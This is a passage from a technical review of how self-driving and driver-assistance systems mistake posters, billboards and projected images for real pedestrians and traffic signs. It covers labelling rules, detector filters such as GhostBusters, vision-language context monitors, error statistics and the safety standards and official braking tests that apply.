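The EuroCity researchers warn against reading their figures as the error rate of a car, since production systems can also check an object's position and size, track it over time and use other sensors. They say a detection rate of about 90% can be acceptable in a driver-assistance system as long as there are almost no false alarms. Posters make that second condition harder to meet because they cause some of the most confident mistakes.

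### When a picture should count as a person

Some researchers need detectors to find people in art, whatever the style. For *SniffyArt* (2023), a dataset of people smelling things in artworks, annotators drew a box around each painted figure whose head was visible and who stood out clearly from the background. *Poses of People in Art* (2023) marks figures with boxes and body points so that art historians can compare postures.

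A box around a picture of a person can be right under one set of labeling instructions and wrong under another, which matters when deciding who is at fault. Whether the box is a mistake depends on what the label "person" is meant to cover. Tagging depictions is the most flexible option, since each user can then keep them, reject them or train on them as a separate class.

Labelling depictions is also cheap. For *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for detecting people with very small computers, human labellers checked the validation and test images. They marked whether each image contained a person and ticked a further box for a depiction, a reflection or a picture of a picture. The work cost 10 cents an image and $7,089.80 in total, which implies about 71,000 images. Drawing a box around every poster in a crowded street would cost more.

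### A fault in the detector or in the whole system

The Ben-Gurion researchers call detectors "feature matchers" and blame the training data, which they say contained no pictures labelled as fakes. Elhafsi and colleagues say that detecting a stop sign pictured on a billboard is arguably correct, and they blame how the system uses that detection.

The first view fits pictures of people better. Driving software detects pedestrians because they are vulnerable and may step into the road, neither of which is true of a person printed on an advert. Waymo's rule and the "live person" definition both count a box around that picture as an error, whatever the planner does with it. Elhafsi and colleagues mention billboards with pictures of pedestrians as a similar case, but the only detections they describe as correct are those of stop signs and traffic lights.

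The usual training sets teach the difference between real objects and pictures of them weakly, or leave it out on purpose. That is a fairer description than the Ben-Gurion team's account, in which the sets contain only real objects. Street images are full of posters, so detectors have seen plenty of them. Some datasets label posters as fakes, and others treat them as background, which also teaches detectors that they aren't people. The EuroCity study did not use the separate class for depictions in training.

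The labels give a detector little guidance on telling real signs from pictures of them. In the Waymo dataset, introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), annotators labelled signs in the lidar data but only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images. nuScenes has no class for traffic signs. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, BDD100K, another common driving dataset, does not distinguish working traffic lights from those a car should disregard. COCO has a class for stop signs, but its label format has no rule for a stop sign on a poster.

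*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes a dataset in which annotators give every pixel a class. Permanently mounted commercial signs belong to a class called "static", along with street lights and the backs of traffic signs. By that rule, a stop sign printed on a fixed billboard would presumably be "static" too, and a model that called it a traffic sign would be wrong. Whether the detection is correct therefore depends partly on how the dataset defines a traffic sign.

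Even with a stricter definition, driving software would still have to decide which of the signs it detects apply to the car. At many junctions, a camera can see a real stop sign that faces the side road. It has a post, a metal face and the right height, and every annotator would label it as a sign, but it does not apply to the car. A sign pictured on a billboard is another case of the same task, so the second view fits signs better.

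### Whether more labelled examples would help

Posters of people are common enough to collect in advance. *WiderPerson* has about one fake person marked per image. Posters also often have a visible frame or caption, or appear on a bus. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* suggests training on depictions and reflections as extra classes. The paper didn't test this, but it did test an extra class for cyclists and other riders, whom detectors also confuse with pedestrians. Adding that class lowered the pedestrian miss rate slightly, from 11.0% to 10.3%, when confusing the two counted as an error. A rider's bicycle is probably an easier clue than the edge of a poster.

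*Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU* (2018) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers ran a trained detector over road scenes, kept the frames in which it wrongly reported a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.3, and added those frames to the training data. False positives fell, but so did overall accuracy. The researchers suspect that the network was learning to filter out false positives instead of learning to detect pedestrians. A milder version of the method avoided the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate the most confident mistakes. The objects mistaken for pedestrians were typical of road scenes and may not have been posters, but the result matches what the calculation above predicts for a small network that can't find a clue to separate the two groups.

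Another approach is to give a vision-language model the labelling rule in words. Vats and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 on 101 Waymo images, which they selected by hand because the official labels sometimes break Waymo's rules. When the prompt was only the word "pedestrian", 79% of the pixels the model marked were correct. The full instructions raised this to 81%, and a condensed version to 84%. When the researchers picked out the relevant rules for each image and had a second instance of the model criticise the result, the figure reached 91%.

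The same team's later system, described in *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026), stores lessons from earlier corrections, for example that a reflection in a shop window is not a pedestrian, and retrieves them when part of a new image looks similar. *InsightSeg* reports 94% on nearly the same set of images. These figures cover every kind of error, including cyclists and badly drawn outlines, so the improvement on posters alone could be larger or smaller. Repeated calls to a large model are also too slow for braking. The method looks more useful for finding posters that annotators have wrongly boxed as people, before a faster detector trains on those labels.

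Extra training examples would probably teach a detector to reject many stop signs pictured on billboards. Elhafsi and colleagues object to relying on this because developers usually add such examples after a failure, and they consider waiting for a failure unacceptable in driving. The objection is stronger for signs than for people, since posters of stop signs are rare and the next odd case may be a sign on a T-shirt or in the back of a van. Labels that link each real sign to the lanes it governs would address which signs apply to a car, but an annotator can't always supply them from one image because the sign's road may be out of view.

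## Tests of software that checks whether an object fits its surroundings

Developers can also leave the detector unchanged and add a context monitor, software that checks whether a detected object makes sense where it appears. A good monitor could reject a stop sign on a billboard even if the detector's training data contained no such scene. Researchers have built monitors from small purpose-made networks, language models that reason about a description of the scene, and collections of normal scenes to compare with new ones.

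### GhostBusters and its five networks

The Ben-Gurion team designed GhostBusters to check each sign a detector reports before the car acts on it. They compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and listed seven properties that might distinguish them, including size and focus. GhostBusters uses four of these properties. It crops the sign and its surroundings from the frame and prepares a different input for each of four small convolutional networks.

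| Network | What it receives | What can expose a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The brightness of each pixel, without colour | A projected sign that is brighter than a real one |
| Surface | The sign itself, in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through the sign |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A position in the sky or the middle of the road |
| Depth | A map of how far each part of the image moves as the car drives | A picture that moves exactly as the wall around it does |

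Each network passes on its internal activations, which carry more detail than a yes-or-no answer. A fifth network combines them and classifies the sign as real or fake. If a phantom sign appears on a smooth white wall, for example, the surface network may detect nothing unusual, but the context network can still detect that the post is missing.

For comparison with GhostBusters, the team trained a single network on the whole image. They had decided against this design because they expected the network to rely mostly on brightness and to fail on a phantom that was no brighter than a real sign. With thresholds that gave no false alarms, the single network missed 2.4% of phantoms and GhostBusters missed 0.6%.

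The team also reports that GhostBusters cut the share of phantoms that the seven research sign detectors accepted from more than 80% to 0.01%. A filter that misses 0.6% of phantoms would cut it only to about 0.5% or 0.6%, so the 0.01% probably comes from the other threshold the team tried, which did not guarantee zero false alarms.

### What zero false alarms can mean

A false alarm here is a real sign that GhostBusters rejects, so a car that relied on the filter could drive through a real stop sign. The test used 5,108 images of real and projected signs in total. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce a perfect run only about 5% of the time. If half the images, 2,554, show real signs, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 0.12%, or one real sign in 850. If only 1,000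 show real signs, the limit is 0.3%.

The team tuned the threshold to give zero false alarms, so the zero partly reflects that choice. If they tuned it on the test images, they in effect set it just beyond the most suspicious of the *n* real signs. A new real sign then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of looking even more suspicious, which is one in 2,555 if half the images show real signs. The 3/*n* limit also holds in this case.

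Both calculations assume independent images, but a dashcam records many near-identical frames of the same sign. The phantom images came from drives past only nine surfaces, and the team trained the networks on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. If frames of the same wall ended up in both sets, the networks may have learned to recognise the wall.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model trained to judge short driving videos. The model's accuracy was 94% when the test videos were variants of training scenes, but only about 73% when the researchers held back whole groups of scenes from training.

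A larger limitation is that GhostBusters was trained on signs at night and on projections. In daylight, a paper poster reflects the sun much as a metal sign does, and its print is smooth, so the light and surface networks have little to distinguish the two. The depth network might detect that a printed sign moves with the rest of the billboard. The context network might detect the advert around the sign, but its training examples of wrong surroundings were random patches of road scenes, few of which are likely to have been adverts.

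GhostBusters also checks only signs. A version for people would have to meet the braking threshold from the earlier example, which required evidence that cut the odds of a real person by a factor of 9,000. If a filter catches 99.4% of pictures and wrongly rejects at most 0.12% of real people, a rejection is guaranteed to cut those odds only by a factor of about 850. To demonstrate a factor of 9,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the filter on about 27,000 independent images of real people without it rejecting any.

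### Describing the scene to a language model

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that needs no examples of phantoms. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts free text compares the camera image with a long list of phrases that combine objects with places, such as a stop sign "on a billboard" or a cyclist "near the road". The matching phrases form a written list of what the camera shows.

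The monitor inserts this list into a prompt for a language model, text-davinci-003. The prompt contains a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light. For each object, the model has to assess whether it is common, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

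In simulation, the monitor flagged 15 of the 16 stop signs on billboards and posters (94%). The scenes imitate the billboard that stopped Andy Weedman's Tesla. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 70%.

Two standard anomaly detectors did far worse. One, which measures how uncertain the object detector is, flagged 13%. The other, which measures how different an image looks from normal driving, flagged 31%. Both results make sense because an object detector can be confident about a stop sign on a billboard, and nothing in the scene looks unfamiliar.

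The monitor's weakness was false alarms, which it raised on 9% of observations in ordinary stop sign scenes and 46% in ordinary traffic light scenes. At two observations a second, the traffic light rate is nearly one false alarm every second.

Most of these errors came from the written description. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor flagged all 16 cases, and false alarms in the traffic light scenes fell to 15%. In one scene without a billboard, the detector described a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, so a car that acted on this description would ignore the sign.

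The language model also made mistakes. It once classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal, on the grounds that a self-driving car should recognise and obey stop signs. The classification reversed when the researchers changed the order of the objects in the description, which should not affect a safety monitor's output.

The monitor is also a poor replacement for ordinary error checks. When the car's object detector made plain mistakes in normal scenes, the language model flagged only 9% of them, while the uncertainty measure flagged 80%. But at the setting used, the uncertainty measure also raised false alarms on 46% of correct observations, so neither method would be enough alone.

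### Comparing the scene with a store of normal ones

The monitor in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings instead of a written description. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of an image, and similar pieces get similar lists.

Before the car drives, the researchers collect images from normal simulated trips. A vision model called DINOv2 divides each one into 256 patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. During a drive, the monitor does the same with each new image and searches the store for the closest match to each patch. It measures the match between two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity,

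*a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. If even the best match is poor, the monitor flags an anomaly. The researchers set the threshold by comparing each normal trip with the other trips, since consecutive images from one trip are so alike that they would make the threshold too strict.

Another version of the monitor works with whole objects. Two more models find and outline the objects in the image, and the monitor averages the embeddings inside each outline. A final filter removes small isolated patches, which are usually noise. On the billboard scenes, this version flagged 17% of the frames that contained the anomaly and raised false alarms on 11% of the frames without it. Even after filtering, the patch-based version flagged 4% and raised false alarms on 33%.

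Billboards are hard for this method because the store already contains billboards and stop signs, so each part of the image has a close match and only the combination is unusual. The method did better on trucks carrying traffic lights, where the object version flagged 54% of frames. But the patch version sometimes flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck that was missing from the store, and missed the traffic light on it. A larger store that included the truck would reduce false alarms, but it would not help the monitor identify which combinations matter.

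Ronecker and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a large vision-language model, on the same scenes. It flagged 12% of the billboard frames, with false alarms on 3%.

### Counting billboards or counting frames

The 94% and 12% results come from the same simulated scenes but are not directly comparable, because the two studies counted different things. Elhafsi and colleagues counted a billboard as caught if the monitor raised at least one alert while the billboard was in view, whereas Ronecker and colleagues scored each frame separately.

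If frames are independent, the formula for a false sign that has to work only once also gives the chance of at least one alert. At two frames a second, a billboard in view for ten seconds appears in 20 frames. At GPT-4o's 12% detection rate per frame, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.88<sup>20</sup>, or 92%. Its 3% false alarm rate gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in ten seconds of ordinary driving. The last column shows the chances if the monitor has to flag two frames in a row before the car responds.

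| Monitor | Scene | Frames flagged | At least one alert in 20 frames | Two alerts in a row in 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Billboard in view | 12% | 92% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing unusual | 3% | 46% | 2% |
| Object embeddings | Billboard in view | 17% | 98% | 39% |
| Object embeddings | Nothing unusual | 11% | 90% | 19% |

Results from successive real frames are correlated, because the camera records nearly the same billboard half a second later and the model will probably give the same answer. In the extreme case, a model might recognise 12% of billboards in every frame and the rest in none, so it would flag 12% of frames and catch 12% of billboards, however long they stayed in view. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o would catch between 12% and 92% of billboards, and only counting results by billboard could narrow that range.

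By the same calculation, random false alarms could explain the 94%, but results from the anomaly detector that measured unusual appearance make this unlikely. In the billboard scenes, the language-model monitor raised false alarms on 14% of observations with no billboard in view. Independent random alerts at that rate would catch 95% of billboards that stayed in view for 20 observations. But the anomaly detector raised false alarms on 30% of observations in these scenes and caught only 31% of the billboards.

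Counting by billboard also ignores timing. An alert in the last frame before the car passes the billboard counts as much as one from 100 metres away, even though the car may have stopped in the road before the late alert came. It would be more useful to count only alerts that come before the car brakes, and to report the number of false alarms per hour as well.

### Newer vision-language models

Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o are now old models. Later monitors mostly give a newer vision-language model the image itself, which avoids the faulty written descriptions. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photographs from real roads.

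The SAVANT method first has the model describe four parts of the scene separately: the street, the signs and other infrastructure, the movable objects, and the weather and light. A fifth query gives the model the image and all four descriptions and asks whether the scene is anomalous. Compared with simpler prompts, this raised the share of anomalies the model caught by about 18.5 percentage points. The researchers then used SAVANT to label thousands of images and trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to judge images in one step. The smaller model caught 90.8% of anomalous scenes and classified 93.8% of all images correctly.

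About half the test images were anomalous, so these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3%. At two images a second, that would be one false alarm every 16 seconds, although ordinary roads may produce fewer because the test images came from a collection of difficult scenes. The 90.8% figure covers every kind of anomaly, and 82% of the anomalous scenes in the wider dataset involved movable objects, so it is not an estimate for billboards. Google's Gemini produced the initial test labels, and two people then corrected them.

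The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues published in November 2026 is more relevant to the billboard problem because it evaluates what the car did rather than how strange the scene looks. It classifies driving past a stop sign on a billboard as normal and braking for it as an anomaly.

A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, receives 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's decisive action, and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a short text describing how the car actually moved and compares this with its prediction. In one example, the word "STOP" appeared on a billboard above a motorway. The model predicted that a good driver would continue, because nobody would mount a real stop sign there. The car had braked from 45 mph to a standstill, so the monitor reported an anomaly.

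On 235 computer-generated videos, the monitor caught 77% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 12% of the normal clips. Without the separate prediction or the text about the car's motion, the model caught 54% of the anomalies in the same videos and raised false alarms on 7% of the normal clips. A variant in which people marked the best moment to end the first clip caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car failed to respond to a real hazard. Half of that variant's errors came from one group of scenes with a mural, where it correctly judged 10 of 31 clips, compared with 19 for the simpler method.

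The prompt told the model to distinguish physical hazards from pictures. In the simpler method, this instruction raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. The researchers chose its wording from more than 30 versions by testing them on the same videos, so some of the improvement may disappear on new ones. The result still shows that a current model can often apply the distinction when told to. A monitor on the road would need to apply it while also checking for everything else that can go wrong.

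### How well the models use the image

A monitor may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about driving, first with a photograph and then with a blank image. The models still gave confident driving decisions with the blank image. Some were also biased towards yes or no. In bad-weather scenes, Moondream was right 76% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 47% when it was no, while SmolVLM had the opposite bias.

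All six models did little better than chance on negated questions, such as whether headlights are *not* required. This is a concern because a context monitor often has to determine that a sign does not apply, for example, or that a person is not really there. Developers could reduce the problem by using positively worded options, as Adejumo and colleagues do with "continue" and "stop".

Small models also have difficulty with position. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, which can run on the computers in cars. They made pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way a vehicle faced, and tested whether a simple classifier could recover the difference from the models' internal activations.

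The activations clearly showed whether an object was present, but were much less reliable for spatial details such as its orientation. Even simple information became harder to recover as the object moved further away. A small monitor might therefore make the same mistake as the detector, because it could detect a distant stop sign before it could identify the sign as part of a billboard.

Movement could help expose a billboard, but vision-language models are weak at judging it. In Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz's *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best of more than 25 models answered 57% of questions about short image sequences correctly. The models did well on static objects but poorly on how vehicles were moving. People scored 65% when they watched the images as an animation, but at most 56% when they saw them side by side in one picture,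 as the models usually did. The format of the images may therefore explain part of the gap between the models and people.

Models that read the scene can also be misled by the words printed in it.

### Delay and the response to an alert

A monitor can prevent a needless stop only if it finishes its check in time. The table compares three monitors at 77 km/h, the speed of the Li Auto L9 before it braked in Hubei.

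| Monitor | Time per check | Distance travelled | Hardware in the test | Response to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | 1.2 milliseconds | 3 cm | Desktop graphics card | The car can distrust the sign |
| Cosmos-Reason1 monitor | 0.5 seconds | 10 m | High-end desktop graphics card | Hands over to a fail-safe system |
| Qwen3.8 monitor | 47 seconds | 1 km | Data-centre chip | None; it reviews recordings |

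The Qwen3.8 monitor by Adejumo and colleagues takes a median of 47 seconds in the variant with hand-marked clips. It also can't assess the car's reaction until that reaction has started, so even a much faster version would report a needless stop only after the car had begun to brake. Engineers could use it to search recorded drives for such stops. The developers could also apply the comparison to the path the car plans to take, but they have not tested this.

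Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed the Cosmos-Reason1 monitor to run in the car once or twice a second. They cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second by storing the model's weights in a more compact form, using a faster method for its main calculation and limiting the answer to a few words. If the check began when the L9 started to brake hard, the car would slow by about 14 km/h before the result arrived. Cancelling the braking then would prevent a full stop. Checking earlier, when the camera first detects the vans, could prevent the sudden slowdown too.

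Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than speed. On clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, the monitor caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal stretches. It checked a new stretch every two seconds, so it would raise a false alarm about once every four seconds of normal driving. If only one stretch in 1,000 contained a hazard, there would be about 600 false alarms for each correct alert. A more heavily compressed version flagged fewer normal stretches but caught only 7 of the 66 hazards. None of the clips tested the monitor on billboards.

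Runwal and colleagues propose that the car respond only after the monitor detects an anomaly several times in a row. As the frame-counting table shows, this removes many false alarms but can also remove most correct ones. The method works less well if the model repeats its mistakes from frame to frame, and each additional check delays the response by half a second. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

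After an alert, the monitor hands control to a fail-safe system, whose safest option may be to slow down or stop. That is sensible for a fallen tree, but for a stop sign on a billboard it could cause the same needless stop that the monitor was supposed to prevent. To be useful for depicted objects, a monitor has to identify which detection the car should disregard, as GhostBusters does, rather than just warn that the scene is strange.

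Ignoring a detection is riskier than stopping, because the monitor may be wrong. If the monitor flags a distant stop sign as out of place, the car could slow gently at first, as it might for a possible pedestrian.

### Driving models that use language

Some researchers build language models into driving software, hoping the models' general knowledge will help with unusual scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in simulation, including two that use language models, SimLingo and Orion. Each unusual scene had a normal counterpart at the same place with the same traffic. The driving models had not been trained on the unusual scenes.

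In one type of scene, an advert or bus stop showed a picture of a walking child or a red traffic light, and the car was supposed to drive on. The published scores combine these scenes with others that call for no reaction, such as roadworks in the opposite lane. Across this group, SimLingo's score fell by 6% compared with the normal scenes and Orion's by 8%. The score of TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar but no language model, fell by 2%. SimLingo also drove about 10% slower on average, so it may have reacted mildly to things it should have ignored. These results provide no evidence that language helped, but because the scores are combined, they can't show how any model responded to the pictures alone.

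All four of the best models failed when there was a wall across the road. Four of the five walls showed a picture of a road and the fifth showed bricks. The car had to stop and wait for a minute until the wall disappeared. The models scored about 100 on the same routes without a wall and zero with one. In one run, SimLingo identified a vehicle in the picture and adjusted its path to follow the pictured road.

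The pictures cannot explain all of these failures. Every model also failed the test with the brick wall, and PlanT 2.0 failed with the other walls too, although it gets the positions of objects directly from the simulator and processes no images. TransFuser++ had lidar but still failed to stop. Training had rarely or never included a completely blocked road, and the models also performed badly when trucks or hay bales blocked the way. Lidar can supply the correct distance, but the driving model still has to learn to stop for a solid surface across the road.

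SimLingo can also describe in words what it is doing, but these descriptions can lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it collided in 87% of these scenes.

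## What safety standards and official tests ask for

A developer who wants to put such software on the road has to argue that the whole car is safe. Pictures make this harder because they can cause a crash even when nothing in the car is broken. The Li Auto L9, for example, braked for printed vans without any fault in its hardware. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard for electronic systems, deals with faults such as loose wires and failed chips. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cars that work as built and still behave dangerously.

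### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by shortfalls in a function's specification or performance. A detector that can't tell a photograph of a person from a real person has such a shortfall, called a functional insufficiency. It leads to dangerous behaviour only in combination with a triggering condition, such as a bus with that photograph on its side.

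The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards through road tests, simulation and incident reports, and then treat them the same way. After the Ben-Gurion experiments and the crash in Hubei, no developer can reasonably claim that pictures of people and vehicles are an unknown condition. However, a developer who knows about the general problem may still not know which photograph will stop the car, because nobody can list next year's adverts.

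ISO 21448 sets no numerical limit on risk. The developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum crash rate, and has to justify it. Two companies can therefore follow the standard and accept quite different rates of needless braking.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, adds the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. It also calls for developers to track indicators that would show a claim is no longer true once the car is in service. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach to machine learning, including the choice and checking of training data. A developer who follows it should have a written answer to whether a person on a poster counts as a person, a question on which public datasets disagree.

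In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) argue that driving functions built on vision-language models in effect fall outside ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, because these standards give little concrete guidance on how to check them. They propose a test before deployment, in which a model lists the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images and a program compares its answers with lists made by people. The eight rules in the model's instructions tell it to leave out pedestrians on pavements but don't mention pictures of people. A developer would have to add a rule about such pictures before the test could reliably measure whether a model mistakes them for real people.

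The criticism is fair about test methods, but the basic reasoning of ISO 21448 still applies, because a bus advert can be a triggering condition for any kind of model.

### A printed person as a triggering condition

Suppose the developer of a city robotaxi lists "life-size person on a bus side" as a triggering condition. The hazard is that the robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it. Engineers estimate how severe such a crash would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could prevent the harm. Because nobody is at the wheel of the robotaxi, prevention depends on the driver behind, who can see the brake lights but not why the robotaxi is braking.

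The figures in this example are invented. A self-driving car passes a bus with a life-size picture of a person on it once every 50 miles, and one pass in 1,000 ends in a hard stop. If 5% of hard stops lead to a rear-end crash, that makes one crash per million miles. The developer's acceptance criterion is one crash per 10 million miles, so hard stops have to become ten times rarer.

| | Before changes | Target |
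|---|---|---|
| Passes per hard stop | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Miles per hard stop | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Miles per rear-end crash | 1 million | 10 million |

The developer could train the detector on labelled adverts, compare the lidar points with the shape of a body, or have the car slow gently before deciding to stop hard. Restricting the route might work for a single billboard but not for buses. The first two changes also create a new hazard, because software that ignores pictures of people on buses may also ignore a passenger who has just got off one. That hazard needs its own entry and a far stricter limit, for the same reason that the braking threshold was so low.

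To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 passes by an advert ends in a hard stop, testers need 30,000 independent passes with no hard stops. At two minutes each, these would take 1,000 hours on a track, and most would add almost no evidence if they used the same poster. A realistic programme would run most of the passes in simulation with many different adverts, then use a smaller number of track runs to check that the simulator's results match the real vehicle's. It would also need runs with a real obstacle in front of the bus.

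Once the robotaxis are in service, the developer has to watch for signs that the claim is wrong. A fleet that drives 500,000 miles a week should stop for an advert about once a week if it meets the target. Four or more of these stops would occur by chance in only about 2% of weeks, so four is a sensible alarm threshold. Someone still has to find out which stops involved adverts, because the car will have logged each advert as a pedestrian. The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues built to review recordings is slow, so it would suit this job better than braking.

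### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

The worked example counts only hard stops, but a detector makes many other mistakes, most of which do not matter. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) propose a way to score these mistakes. They treat the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, given the perception system's output. They split each perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes how two actions compare, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

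In their example, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide with a traffic cone ahead. The cone is between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, but the perception system places it less than a metre left of centre. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10 and a hard stop has a utility of −5. Driving on scores 0 with the cone's true position but −10 with the false one, so the car brakes. Only a third of the error, measured by its squared size, is planning-critical, meaning that it affects the choice between these two actions.

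The same photograph of a person can fall on either side of this division. If it is on the back of a bus that has stopped in the car's lane, the car has to brake anyway, so mistaking the photograph for a pedestrian changes little. If it is on the side of a bus in the next lane, the same mistake could make the car stop when it should keep going. A detector could output the same box and confidence in both cases, and an ordinary accuracy score would count the two errors equally.

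Li and Yang object to scoring an error by how much it changes the car's path, because a long detour around a cone that isn't there may be harmless, while a small swerve into a real one is not. An error can also bring the planner close to a different decision without changing the path. Measuring how close it came is useful for studying rare failures, because a car that nearly brakes for 100 posters appears to make no errors if testers count only stops.

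However, the score depends on the values the planner assigns to outcomes. If it assigns no penalty to being hit from behind, a needless stop scores the same on a motorway as on an empty street. The method also needs a planner with an explicit utility function, and a network trained end to end may not have one that engineers can read.

### Three million miles and one new poster

The most familiar evidence for a car's safety is the distance it has driven. The 3/*n* limit from the GhostBusters test applies to miles as well as images. A developer needs about three million independent miles without an error to be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in a million miles. One error raises the requirement to 4.7 million miles, and two raise it to 6.3 million. These distances are long for a small company, but Waymo has already passed 200 million driverless miles.

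For pictures, the assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the distance. A billboard stays where it is, and cars with the same software may all react to it in the same way. Suppose a fleet passes 100 billboards 100 times each and never stops. A standard correction for repeated measurements gives the effective number of passes as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of passes, *m* is the number at each board, and *ρ* runs from 0, if passes of the same board are unrelated, to 1, if they always give the same result.

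| Similarity of results at one board (*ρ*) | Effective passes | Upper limit on the rate of needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Sunlight, traffic and viewing angle vary, so the true value of *ρ* is probably below 1. But even at 0.5, the fleet's drives provide about as much information as 198 separate boards would. Another year of driving past the boards it has already seen would add very little.

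The adverts also change. Suppose that 1% of life-size designs make the car stop every time, but none of these is on the streets during the trial, so the trial records no needless stops. An agency then puts up 50 new designs, and the chance that at least one of them makes cars stop is about 40%. If one does, and each car passes it once every 500 miles, the fleet from the worked example goes from no needless stops to 1,000 a week, though neither the software nor the roads have changed. The alarm at four stops would go off within the first hour or so, if somebody was counting in real time.

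Human drivers make many mistakes too, but they don't usually all make the same one on the same day, as the cars in a fleet can. An average crash rate doesn't show this difference. On the other hand, an operator can correct every car in a fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Retraining a system to correct a mistake produces a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled update under UN Regulation 156, according to a regulatory document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Miles driven by the old version can't automatically count as evidence for the new one. The site also lists the first meeting, on 17 December 2026, of a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information. If its work leads companies to share triggering conditions, a developer could test its cars on posters that had already stopped another company's.

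### Steel plates, parked cars and no posters

Regulators could require a test with pictures regardless of what a developer's safety case contains, but the US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, does not. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* contains two tests for false activation, both in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary imitation cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

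The limit applies only to hard braking. A car that slowed at 2 metres per second squared while checking whether a pedestrian was real would pass, because 0.25 g is about 2.5 metres per second squared.

The rules for these tests also keep billboards from appearing by chance. The car may not drive beneath any overhead structure, including a sign, and testers must keep other stationary objects at least 7.4 metres from its path unless the test calls for them. These restrictions make results easier to repeat, but they remove the surroundings in which the known mistakes happened.

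Under the standard, cars also earn credit for braking for imitations. The pedestrians are mannequins, and the lead vehicle is a soft replica whose outer surface may flutter in the wind. In one test, an adult mannequin stands in the car's path, facing away, with its legs still. A car whose software ignored every human shape with motionless legs would hit it at up to 55 km/h. Waymo, by contrast, instructs annotators not to label mannequins as people. A car with lidar can follow that rule and still pass the test by braking for any solid object in its lane. A camera system that brakes only for recognised classes has to classify the mannequin as a person, and would need to use depth to distinguish it from a poster.

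Other official rules take different approaches.

| Rule | How it checks for false reactions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US standard FMVSS 127 | Track tests with a steel plate and two parked cars | Final since 2024; the regulator now proposes a 2031 start |
| UN Regulation 152 on emergency braking | Traffic scenes, such as a car ahead turning off or an object behind a guard rail on a bend | In force; amendments under discussion |
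| China's emergency-braking standard, GB/T 39901 | Track tests with vehicles in the next lane and a steel plate | Voluntary, from 2021; a draft mandatory successor followed in 2025 |
| China's draft standard for combined driver assistance | Track tests, road tests and a review of the maker's documents | Out for comment in September 2025, with a planned start in 2027 |
| EU rules on speed assistance | A drive on public roads, with the right speed limit for at least 90% of the distance | Apply to all new cars since July 2024 |
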